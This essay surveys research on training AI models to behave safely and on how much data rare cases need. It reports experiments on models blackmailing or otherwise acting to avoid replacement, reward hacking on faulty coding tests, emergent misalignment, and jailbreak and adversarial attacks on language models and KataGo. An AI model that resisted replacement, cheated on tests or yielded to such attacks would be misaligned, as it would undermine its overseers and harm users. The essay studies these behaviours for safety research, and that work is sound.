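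The largest collection of documents came to more than 300 million tokens, about 100 times as much as the advice dataset, and the blackmail rate was still falling as the researchers added more. This comparison is a little unfair to the documents, because they were used on a model with almost no other safety training, while the advice was used on a finished version of Claude. The 3 million tokens of advice were enough to extend good behavior that Anthropic had already trained extensively, but they might have done much less for a model without that earlier training.

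*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studies how training on documents affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and a model spec is a document, like Claude's constitution, that sets out how a model should behave. In one experiment, two copies of a small model were fine-tuned on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. During midtraining, one copy had read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The conversations fit both explanations, and each copy generalized according to the one it had read. The first came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second became more pro-American in its political opinions.

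They then applied the method to self-preservation. In their tests, a model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and had opportunities to prevent this by harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. Training on the documents and then fine-tuning reduced misbehavior from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, both open models. Fine-tuning on answers that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Using the documents without fine-tuning on good conduct also left the rates much higher than combining the two.

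Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. To reach a similar misbehavior rate, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples when it was first trained on the documents. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times fewer, or 10 times fewer when the examples included reasoning. These comparisons exclude the documents, which totaled 41 million tokens, so the method may not reduce the total amount of data. But it does reduce the number of situations in which a developer has to demonstrate good behavior, which matters most for coverage. With 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did nearly as well without the documents, so enough demonstrations could make up for the lack of explanation, at least on this test.

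Another of their experiments comes close to a direct comparison of coverage and explanation. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and a third, just as long as the second, added detailed subrules. Both additions improved behavior. They also measured how often models misused their safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. In Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. For the same amount of text, explaining the rules helped more than spelling out more cases.

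### OpenAI's contrary result

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and choose well making up about 1% of the training text. When asked to choose between a good action and a bad one, the base model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without these documents. On questions that no document had covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used documents from this study, but its results are much less encouraging.

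OpenAI wanted to know whether this would work in a more advanced model and on more realistic tests. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of the documents, or about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

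On multiple-choice questions like those used by Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. On most of the seven chat tests, which included conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad AIs. Copies trained on either kind did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On one test, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved best. On tests of agents, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

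The studies differ in several ways that could account for the disagreement.

| Study | What the documents contained | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of a constitution, and stories about good AIs | A small amount of general chat | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a model spec and its reasons | Conversations that follow the spec | Agent misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7% |
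| OpenAI | Scenarios in which an AI chooses well | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training | No significant difference on agent tests |

The difference in results may come from the later training. Li and colleagues got their large improvements only when fine-tuning on good conduct followed the documents, and OpenAI left that step out to isolate the effect of the documents. The content may matter too. OpenAI's documents were mostly about what an AI did in a particular scenario, though they also gave its reasons, while the other two collections discussed general principles at length. The amount of data is probably not the explanation, since OpenAI used about eight times as much as Li and colleagues and roughly as much as Anthropic's largest collection.

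The choice of tests also matters. Anthropic's main result for documents is about blackmail, one of the few tests on which OpenAI also found that documents about good AIs worked better than documents about bad ones. The two companies may therefore disagree mainly about how far the result generalizes. OpenAI tried a wider range of situations, so its result deserves more weight on unfamiliar cases. Its experiment is worth repeating with safety fine-tuning added after training on the documents.

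Other attempts have had mixed results. After many weeks of failed attempts, the Google DeepMind team found that chat examples improved behavior on all four of their safety tests and that documents helped on most of them. Their early models could list the values in the documents but didn't reliably act on them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a model compassion for animals. They found that the advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, which suggests that good behavior learned from little data can also be lost with little further training.

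### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Bad behavior can also spread from narrow data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, written without any warning to the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with different models and kinds of data, including examples of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a high score).

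These results are hard to reconcile with piecemeal learning, the premise that what a model learns about behavior in one situation applies mainly to similar situations. They fit better with the persona theory, in which fine-tuning selects a whole character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside the affected models that corresponded to misaligned characters. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore good behavior.

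A few hundred examples is very little, but these models had behaved well before the bad data, so the good examples only had to restore behavior that earlier training had built. If a small dataset can restore good behavior, another small dataset can undo it, and a developer who trains a model on millions of new tasks has many chances to include such a dataset by accident.

How a trained behavior generalizes seems to depend on how the model interprets it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved worse in unrelated situations. But when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model cheated just as much and behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Another team reports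 no measurable benefit from the technique on the models they tried, so it may not work for every model.

Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection from documents. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training. The model passed every test of whether it believed this, and it defended the idea in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than a model that had never seen the documents. In a further experiment, training on documents did link cheating to a trait that the model didn't already associate with it, a tendency to judge actions by their consequences.

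Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association but do not easily override an old one. This might help to explain OpenAI's result, if pretraining had already given the model strong associations about how AIs behave. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories helped despite competing with decades of science fiction. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of training problems, but their result is still a warning about rare cases, because it suggests that a model can pass a wide range of tests on a principle and then fail to follow it after further training.

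Training a model to behave well in one subject can also improve its behavior in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11 percentage points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. The gain on a general test of misalignment was under 4 points and could have been due to chance.

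In a related experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations from many subjects but rewarded only general helpfulness. None of the ten tests they checked improved significantly, while rewarding the good traits on the same data improved seven. The benefit came from what the training rewarded in difficult situations, not from exposure to them alone, much as Anthropic's advice conversations helped only after Claude had rewritten the answers.

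Developers don't always want a trained behavior to spread to new situations. The Google DeepMind team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, using examples that each looked reasonable. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example contained an unclear request, so the data included no requests that the model should answer directly. A small dataset can be enough to teach a behavior but may still need examples of situations where the behavior is wrong.

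### Good conduct and resistance to attackers

Most of this evidence concerns a model's own conduct, not its resistance to attackers. The blackmail tests tempt a model to do wrong, but nobody searches thousands of wordings for one that works. A fall from 22% to 1% therefore doesn't show how often a determined user could still get dangerous instructions. Both rates are also averages over a limited set of scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same type of test, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which it would do serious harm.

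The two kinds of safety overlap somewhat, however. Jagadeesh and colleagues added prompts that told their models to act as a bad medical adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary model's average score fell by 0.25, while the average score of the model trained on good traits fell by 0.12. The prompts were fixed, which made this a much easier test than an attacker who adapts.

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested adaptive attacks on models with up to 8 billion weights. They first trained on examples of successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, but the defense generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Claude's constitution, none of which contained harmful requests or jailbreaks. They also subtracted the effects of a similar adapter trained on material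 without moral content. In their main model, this raised the failure rate of multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points.

That is good evidence that lessons about conduct can carry over to attacks the training never covered. But the adapter raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points in two tests of false refusal, so part of the extra resistance may have come from greater caution in general. Lowet and Kurzeja also did not test attackers who can access the adapter and search for inputs that defeat it.

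## The view that the reliability demanded sets the cost

Unlike the first two views, which concern how models learn, the third concerns how people judge them. On this view, people usually judge a capability by its average performance or its best attempt, but safety by its worst performance. A model that fails at 5 of every 100 coding tasks is still a useful programmer, but failing to refuse 5 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon makes it a dangerous product. Capabilities also fail in rare cases, and removing those failures would take just as much work, but people seldom insist on it.

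No single author makes this whole argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws the distinction between ordinary and catastrophic failures. Other researchers provide the mathematics of repeated attempts and rare losses, and the best evidence about capability comes from the board game Go.

### High stakes and low stakes

In *Low Stakes Alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. Developers can then train a model on the cases that come up, without anticipating rare ones. When a new kind of case appears, the model may handle it badly for a while, but further training fixes the problem before the losses add up to much. Christiano expects a reasonable amount of data to be enough.

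He makes the idea precise with a bound. Over T decisions, the model's total shortfall compared with an aligned model should be at most on the order of

ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that any one decision can cost and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the model can learn from a result. Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of about ρk/√T, so going from 10,000 decisions to 1 million cuts the average to a tenth. Proofs of such bounds cover simpler models than neural networks, though Christiano thinks something similar holds for neural networks too.

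By the same formula, good average performance is not enough when one decision can do irreversible damage on a huge scale. In that case, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and the bound provides no useful guarantee. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate part of the alignment problem.

In an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Daniel Ziegler of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, credited Christiano with this split. Ziegler thought that a low rate of recoverable failures might be acceptable, but that AI systems must never put humanity in a situation it can't recover from. His team therefore aimed for as many "nines" of reliability as possible. A system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

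Christiano's distinction between low and high stakes applies to both safety and capability failures. An offensive joke is a safety failure with little at stake, while a model that lacks the skill to calculate a drug dose correctly could kill someone.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, comes closest to stating the third view outright. According to Navaie, most AI research tries to improve average performance, whereas alignment research has to limit the worst outcomes. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe. Navaie adds that a capability claim is about what a system can do, while a safety claim is about what nobody can make it do. A few successes can establish a capability claim, but no finite set of tests can fully establish a safety claim for a system that accepts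 practically unlimited inputs.

Navaie uses these differences to argue for stricter evidence in safety research, and doesn't argue that capability would take as much work under the same standard. The contrast also describes an ideal more than what researchers do. In a pilot study, Navaie found that four of ten alignment papers reported worst-case or adversarial results. With one person judging so few papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%, but safety researchers evidently report a lot of averages too.

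### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a certain output each time someone asks, and each try is independent of the others. The chance of getting the output at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. That is the programmer's chance of solving the problem, if an automatic test can recognize a correct program, and also the attacker's chance of getting past the model's refusals to help with a weapon. The model is equally unreliable in both cases, but this matters more to the developer, who can't undo a breach, than to the programmer, who can discard 49 failed programs and still succeed.

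The same arithmetic applies to capabilities and refusals when every attempt must succeed. If a task has 50 steps, the model fails each step 5% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the model completes the task only about 8% of the time. To complete it 92% of the time, the model can fail on no more than about 0.17% of steps, a rate 30 times lower. It needs the same failure rate to have a 92% chance of refusing 50 independent requests in a row.

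The programmer's advantage depends on being able to check the answers. Someone who asks for a medical diagnosis 50 times and gets several different answers may not know which to believe. An attacker can have this problem too. They can easily see that a model has complied, but the instructions it gives may be wrong, and testing them may be difficult or dangerous.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to both capability and safety. It used data from earlier experiments in which small open models attempted 128 mathematics problems and attackers tried 159 harmful prompts on models that included Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every try would fail shrank exponentially as the number of tries increased, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all problems or prompts, that chance generally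 shrank much more slowly.

The reason is that some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its average chance per try is still 5%, but after 50 tries it will have solved only about 50% of the problems, not the 92% expected if every problem had a 5% chance. In the real data, a small fraction of problems and prompts had extremely low success rates, which slowed the rise in the average success rate over repeated attempts. One small model from Meta was an exception, because every harmful prompt eventually worked on it. The similarity between mathematics and jailbreaks supports the third view, although it concerns repeated attempts on a finished model, not how much data is needed to make that model more reliable.

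Tries are often not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. A model that always gives its most probable answer will return the same output to the same input, so 50 identical tries amount to one. A provider might also suspend a user's account after a few harmful requests. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts. *Position* (2025) describes a long cycle in which researchers build defenses against known attacks and other researchers find attacks that the defenses don't cover. An attacker needs only one such gap and has no reason to repeat an approach that isn't working.

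### Average loss and largest loss

Rare failures also have little influence on training. Training usually minimizes the expected loss, which is the average error over the training examples. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026) splits such an average into the contributions of different situations:

average risk = sum over all situations of (probability of the situation × average error in it)

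If a model always fails in a situation that makes up 1 in 100,000 cases, fixing this completely would lower the overall failure rate by 0.001 percentage points. Reducing the failure rate in ordinary situations from 2% to 1.9% would lower the overall rate by about 100 times as much.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua work at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving systems. In *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), they imagine a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. If this situation has probability p, getting it wrong every time adds only an amount of order p to the system's expected loss. Training then puts very little pressure on the system to improve, even though the failure could kill the rider.

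The opposite approach is to minimize the largest loss on any example. Training then focuses entirely on the fallen rider until some other case has the largest loss. But this works badly when some labels are wrong, because a single mislabeled example can have the largest loss. If a rater mistakenly marked an ordinary cooking question as harmful, training would concentrate on making the model refuse it.

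In their post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a compromise. They group examples into scenarios that people can name, such as a fallen rider facing traffic, and collect or generate many variations of each. They then calculate the average loss within each scenario and train the system to reduce the highest of these averages. A failure that recurs across many variations raises its scenario's average much more than one wrong label does. The method only covers scenarios that a person or an AI agent has already noticed and named. The post explains the reasoning but gives no failure rates from before and after the method was used, so it is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the method solves it.

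Other standards fall between the average and the maximum loss. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) discusses one of them, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst cases, up to a chosen fraction of all cases. Suppose a model fails in 1 case out of 100,000, and each failure counts as a loss of 1 and each success as 0.

| Standard | Model's loss |
|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 0.00001 |
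| Average over the worst 1% of cases | 0.001 |
| Average over the worst 0.1% of cases | 0.01 |
| Largest loss in any case | 1 |

The same model looks nearly perfect in the first row of the table and useless in the last. If people read a capability score from the top and a safety score from the bottom, safety will appear to need far more work even if nothing else differs.

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average loss over its training examples, even when it teaches refusals, so developers often train safety this way although they are worried about the worst failures. They can partly compensate by overrepresenting rare requests in the training data. A request that accounts for one in a million user requests can account for one in a thousand training examples, provided that developers have thought of it.

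### Rare facts and unusual Go positions

Factual knowledge also has a long tail. If a test has 990 questions about famous events and 10 about obscure ones, a model that knows nothing about the obscure events can still score 99%. Most people would call that an excellent result, but a historian who asks only about the obscure events would find the model useless.

Rare facts could be harder to cover than rare harmful requests. Many facts are largely unrelated, so learning the date of one treaty doesn't help a model give the date of another. But a model that has learned why it shouldn't help with poisoning can apply that lesson to poisons missing from its safety examples. Developers can accept gaps in factual knowledge partly because a model can look up a date or say that it doesn't know. If they required correct answers from memory to every historical question, capability training would need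 enormous coverage.

Go gives a clearer test because attackers have searched for the rare cases in which strong programs fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to defeat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. These programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by exploiting a weakness that made it commit serious blunders. The main attack involves "cyclic" groups, which are stones connected in a loop, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

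In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses, and none held up against newly trained attackers. The weakness looks easy to fix because, as they point out, KataGo's average play is far better than any human's and an opponent has only a limited number of legal moves. A beginner can also learn to defend against the attack.

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defense, adding cyclic positions to the program's training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, using only 8% as much computing power as the defense had taken, it won 92% of games. They also found a different attack that exploits a rule against repeating positions. It won 91% of games when KataGo did a moderate amount of search, or looking ahead, before each move.

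The second defense alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the final version, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version. The new attacker won 81% of games, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

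The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. Cyclic attacks also beat this version.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, with a loop of a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside it. Humans have no trouble with these differences, but what KataGo learned from one variation did not reliably carry over to the next. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer explains that KataGo learns by playing against itself, and that cyclic groups are rare in those games. There are extremely many possible variations, and skill at ordinary fights between groups of stones doesn't generalize well enough to cover the ones KataGo hasn't seen.

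The developer has a similar explanation for the attack on the repetition rule. Versions of Go differ slightly in this rule, but this changes the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions. When the developer changed the rule in the positions the attack creates, the network's predictions stayed the same. It had apparently learned from all the ordinary positions to ignore the rule.

These results are the best support for the third view because they show that a pure skill, unrelated to morality, refusals or human values, can also generalize too narrowly, even when its average level is superhuman. But KataGo learned only Go. A language model is trained on explanations of a vast number of subjects, so it may need fewer examples to recognize a new variation of something it has learned.

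More recent but less rigorous reports suggest that the weakness remains. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a livestream by Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles. Ke said that humans can now beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing in a muddled way, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, but he gave no win rate. A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing well, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of its rare weaknesses.

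### Whether the asymmetry disappears

If the third view is entirely right, safety and capability should need the same amount of rare-case coverage whenever people demand the same failure rate of both. The Go experiments can't confirm this, because they included no safety task. They show that a capability can need a lot of rare-case coverage under a strict standard, but safety might need even more under the same standard. One reason to suspect this is that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas people often disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and training for high reliability is harder when the examples themselves are only 99% reliable.

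The third view attributes the asymmetry to the reliability demanded, but at the standards people normally use, the asymmetry remains. Developers still have to deal with the last few safety failures, even if perfecting a Go program would be just as hard. But if the difficulty comes from how many attempts a model must withstand, developers can reduce it by allowing fewer attempts. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries, compared with 92% in 50 tries. A separate filter that catches 90% of harmful answers would have nearly the same effect, cutting the chance per try to 0.5% and the chance over 50 tries to 22%.

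Neither measure requires more safety examples for the model itself. But both calculations are optimistic, because an attacker may open several accounts or find an input that gets past both the model and the filter.

The main reply to the third view is that some harms require a strict standard. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behavior as behavior that must never occur in the real world. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, its good record on millions of other requests doesn't make up for that, and retraining it afterwards won't undo the deaths. Preventing this takes real work, whether the subject or the standard is the reason.

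That reply is correct for severe and irreversible harms, but not for safety as a whole. It is also correct for some capabilities, such as flying an aircraft. For everyday refusals, a developer can often accept a low failure rate and correct mistakes as they appear. Even then, small failures may add up. Christiano warns that a world full of safeguards could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

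A strict standard can also leave developers with nothing to train on, since testers may never find a failure that rare. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center want to estimate the risk from a model's internal workings instead. For instance, if a catastrophic answer required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10^−40, far too low for it to show up in testing. So far, the center's methods have not outperformed existing ways of estimating rare events by sampling.

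How much training data a strict standard requires also depends on how precise the model has to be. A model might need few examples to learn to refuse nearly all questions about dangerous pathogens. It is much harder to teach it to answer doctors and biology students while refusing every disguised request from an attacker, and rare examples matter most for that task.

Ziegler's team at Redwood tried to combine strictness with usefulness on a simple task, training a filter to reject any story continuation that introduced a new injury. Strict filtering did little harm to the quality of the stories. People then searched for injuries that the filter missed, and the team added these to its training. The filter got better at resisting the kinds of attack it had trained on, but its reliability on ordinary stories did not measurably improve. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing",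 since the team had hoped that training on failures would cut the failure rate by orders of magnitude.

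## How the data needed grows as cases get rarer

Whether the Redwood team's hope was realistic depends on how quickly the data needed grows as the remaining failures get rarer. Researchers have calculated this for several simplified learners. In the mildest result, a case ten times rarer needs ten times as much data, but in others it needs a hundred times as much.

### Counting

If a situation makes up a fraction p of the training examples, it appears pT times on average among T examples drawn at random. To see it 20 times, a developer needs about 20/p examples, which is 20,000 if p is 1 in 1,000 and 200,000 if p is 1 in 10,000.

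That rule covers a single case, but lowering the overall failure rate means dealing with many cases at once. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, works out what happens with about the simplest learner possible, a lookup table. It gets a case right if that case appeared in training even once, and otherwise fails. If case i has probability pᵢ, the expected error after T examples is

error = sum over all cases of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^T

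because the learner fails only when a case comes up in use after missing from all T training examples.

If all cases are equally common, the error falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 cases, about 2,300 more examples cut the error to a tenth of its current level, whatever that level is.

A long tail requires much more data. Many kinds of data roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β puts more of the total probability in rare cases. For β above 1, the lookup table's error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(β−1)/β), where T is the amount of data. With β = 2 this is T^(−1/2), so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times the data. With β = 1.25 it is T^(−1/5), and the same cut takes 100,000 times the data.

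Each case still follows the simple counting rule. The total data needed rises faster because the learner picks up the common cases first, and the remaining cases are harder to find and less useful to learn. This pattern isn't specific to safety, or even to computers. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) points out that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently derived the same formula.

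### Signal and noise

Training a neural network on examples of one case also changes weights that other cases depend on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that, as a result, learning rare cases takes far more data than one would estimate from their frequency alone.

They imagine a network with one hidden layer, trained on one example at a time. In 90% of the examples, the input is of a common type that has two correct labels, and a coin toss decides which one is given. The other 10% are rare inputs, each with one correct label, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. In driving, the common input might be a junction where turning left and going straight are equally sensible, but the data record only what one driver did.

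1. Take a rare input with probability p. One direction in the network's weights determines how it handles that input. Whenever the input appears, training pushes the weights the same way along this direction, because the label never changes. After T examples, these pushes add up to a signal of about pT.
2. The common examples push the weights too. The best prediction for a coin toss is 50-50, but each example shows only one result, so training pushes toward whichever it was. These pushes cancel on average but not exactly, and after T random steps the total is typically about √T away from zero. If the input has d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each push falls along the direction that matters for the rare input. The accumulated noise is therefore about √(T/d).
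3. Dividing the signal by the noise gives pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).
4. To learn the rare input reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about 1, so T must be at least of order 1/(d × p²).

Because p is squared, a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times the data. With d = 1,000, a case that makes up 1 in 100,000 examples needs about 10 million examples, and a case that makes up 1 in a million needs about 1 billion. For a 95% chance of seeing each case at least once, 300,000 and 3 million examples, respectively, would be enough.

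The squared rule matters only for cases rarer than 1 in d. For more common cases, 1/(d × p²) is smaller than 1/p, and the network needs about 1/p examples anyway for the case to appear at all. With a larger d, the squared rule therefore starts to matter only for rarer cases.

To find the overall error, suppose the network has learned every case more common than the i-th and none of the others. The remaining error, ε, is the total probability of the cases it hasn't learned, which is roughly proportional to i^(1−β). The most common of those cases then has a probability proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this for p gives a data requirement of order

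T = 1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

The exponent on ε is exactly twice what the lookup table needs.

| Tail | Error of the lookup table | Data for a tenfold cut | Error of the noisy network | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | T^(−1/2) | 100 times | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| β = 1.25 | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 times | T^(−1/10) | 10 billion times |

The squared rule is a limit on a particular training method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go too far when they describe the slow learning as a fundamental limit on the information in the data, because in their own construction every rare input has a fixed label, and a lookup table could learn it from one appearance. The noise also may not last. In the finished network they describe, the hidden units for rare inputs switch off when a common input appears. A unit that is off receives no update, so the common examples should disturb these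 units less as training succeeds.

The choice of training method can make a large difference. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Kunstner and Bach train it with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce error, and they use all the data at every step to remove random noise. For β above 1, the number of steps has the same exponent as the lookup table, which is half that of the noisy network.

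Kunstner and Bach point out that word frequencies in text follow β = 1, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe β = 2 as "like natural language". At β = 1, plain gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the size of the vocabulary. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, needs only about the square root of that size. Kunstner and Bach use it as a stand-in for Adam, a popular method for training language models. These results count training steps, not examples, but they give good reason not to apply a bound for one method to another.

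### The Chinchilla exponent

As evidence that learning is this slow in practice, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla law, which relates a language model's error to its size and training data. They report that the error falls as T^(−α) with α below 0.1. This figure is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced the law, trained more than 400 models and fitted

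loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent for data is 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and arrived at 0.37.

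The figure below 0.1 probably comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which reports a data exponent of 0.095. Its formula has no term for loss that can't be removed, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out this term can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

The correction greatly reduces the data needed to cut the error a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.1, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that this takes 10^20 times as much data. With 0.28 it takes about 14 million times as much, and with the exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues found, about 300,000 times. The error still falls very slowly as data grows, so the correction weakens Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument without refuting it.

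Even the right exponent would be poor evidence that noise from common cases is the cause. Their formula gives 0.28 if β is about 2.3, but Hutter's gives the same exponent without any noise if β is about 1.4. The loss may also fall as a power law without a long tail in the data. It did when Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks around a network of about 8,000 points, with no power law anywhere in the data.

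Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. Using only measurements of the text, they predicted exponents of 0.185 for a set of short stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and models trained on these texts roughly matched the predictions. They also expect shallow networks to have much worse exponents than deep ones, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture the opposite, that noise compounds from layer to layer. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a bound for one hidden layer could greatly overstate how much data a modern language model needs.

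All of these exponents describe average loss on ordinary text. A model's failure rate on rare harmful requests could fall faster or slower.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Each training step estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, by averaging over a batch of examples. If only rare examples contain anything the model hasn't learned, the rest add noise to that average.

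Their theorem compares this ordinary estimate with one that sets the contribution of every common example to zero. It defines rarity as r = −log₁₀(p), where p is now the total probability of the rare events, so that r is 6 for events that make up one in a million examples. Under two conditions, both estimates are right on average, but

variance of the ordinary estimate ≥ 10^r × variance of the rare-only estimate

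For one-in-a-million events, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance.

Even with the common examples set to zero, a developer needs a number of examples proportional to 1/p to collect enough rare ones. The ordinary estimate has 1/p times the variance, so it needs 1/p times as many examples to be equally precise. Its total is therefore proportional to 1/p², which is the squared rule.

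The first condition is that the common examples' contributions cancel out on average. The second is that rare and common examples make contributions of the same typical size. Liu and Feng say that the second condition is most plausible early in training, when the weights are still close to random. But in ordinary supervised training, the model still has plenty to learn from the common examples at that stage, so the first condition fails. Later, the model has learned the common cases and their contributions become small, unless those cases are ambiguous, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction. Liu and Feng note that neither condition has to hold exactly, but the factor of 10^r is best read as how bad the problem can get.

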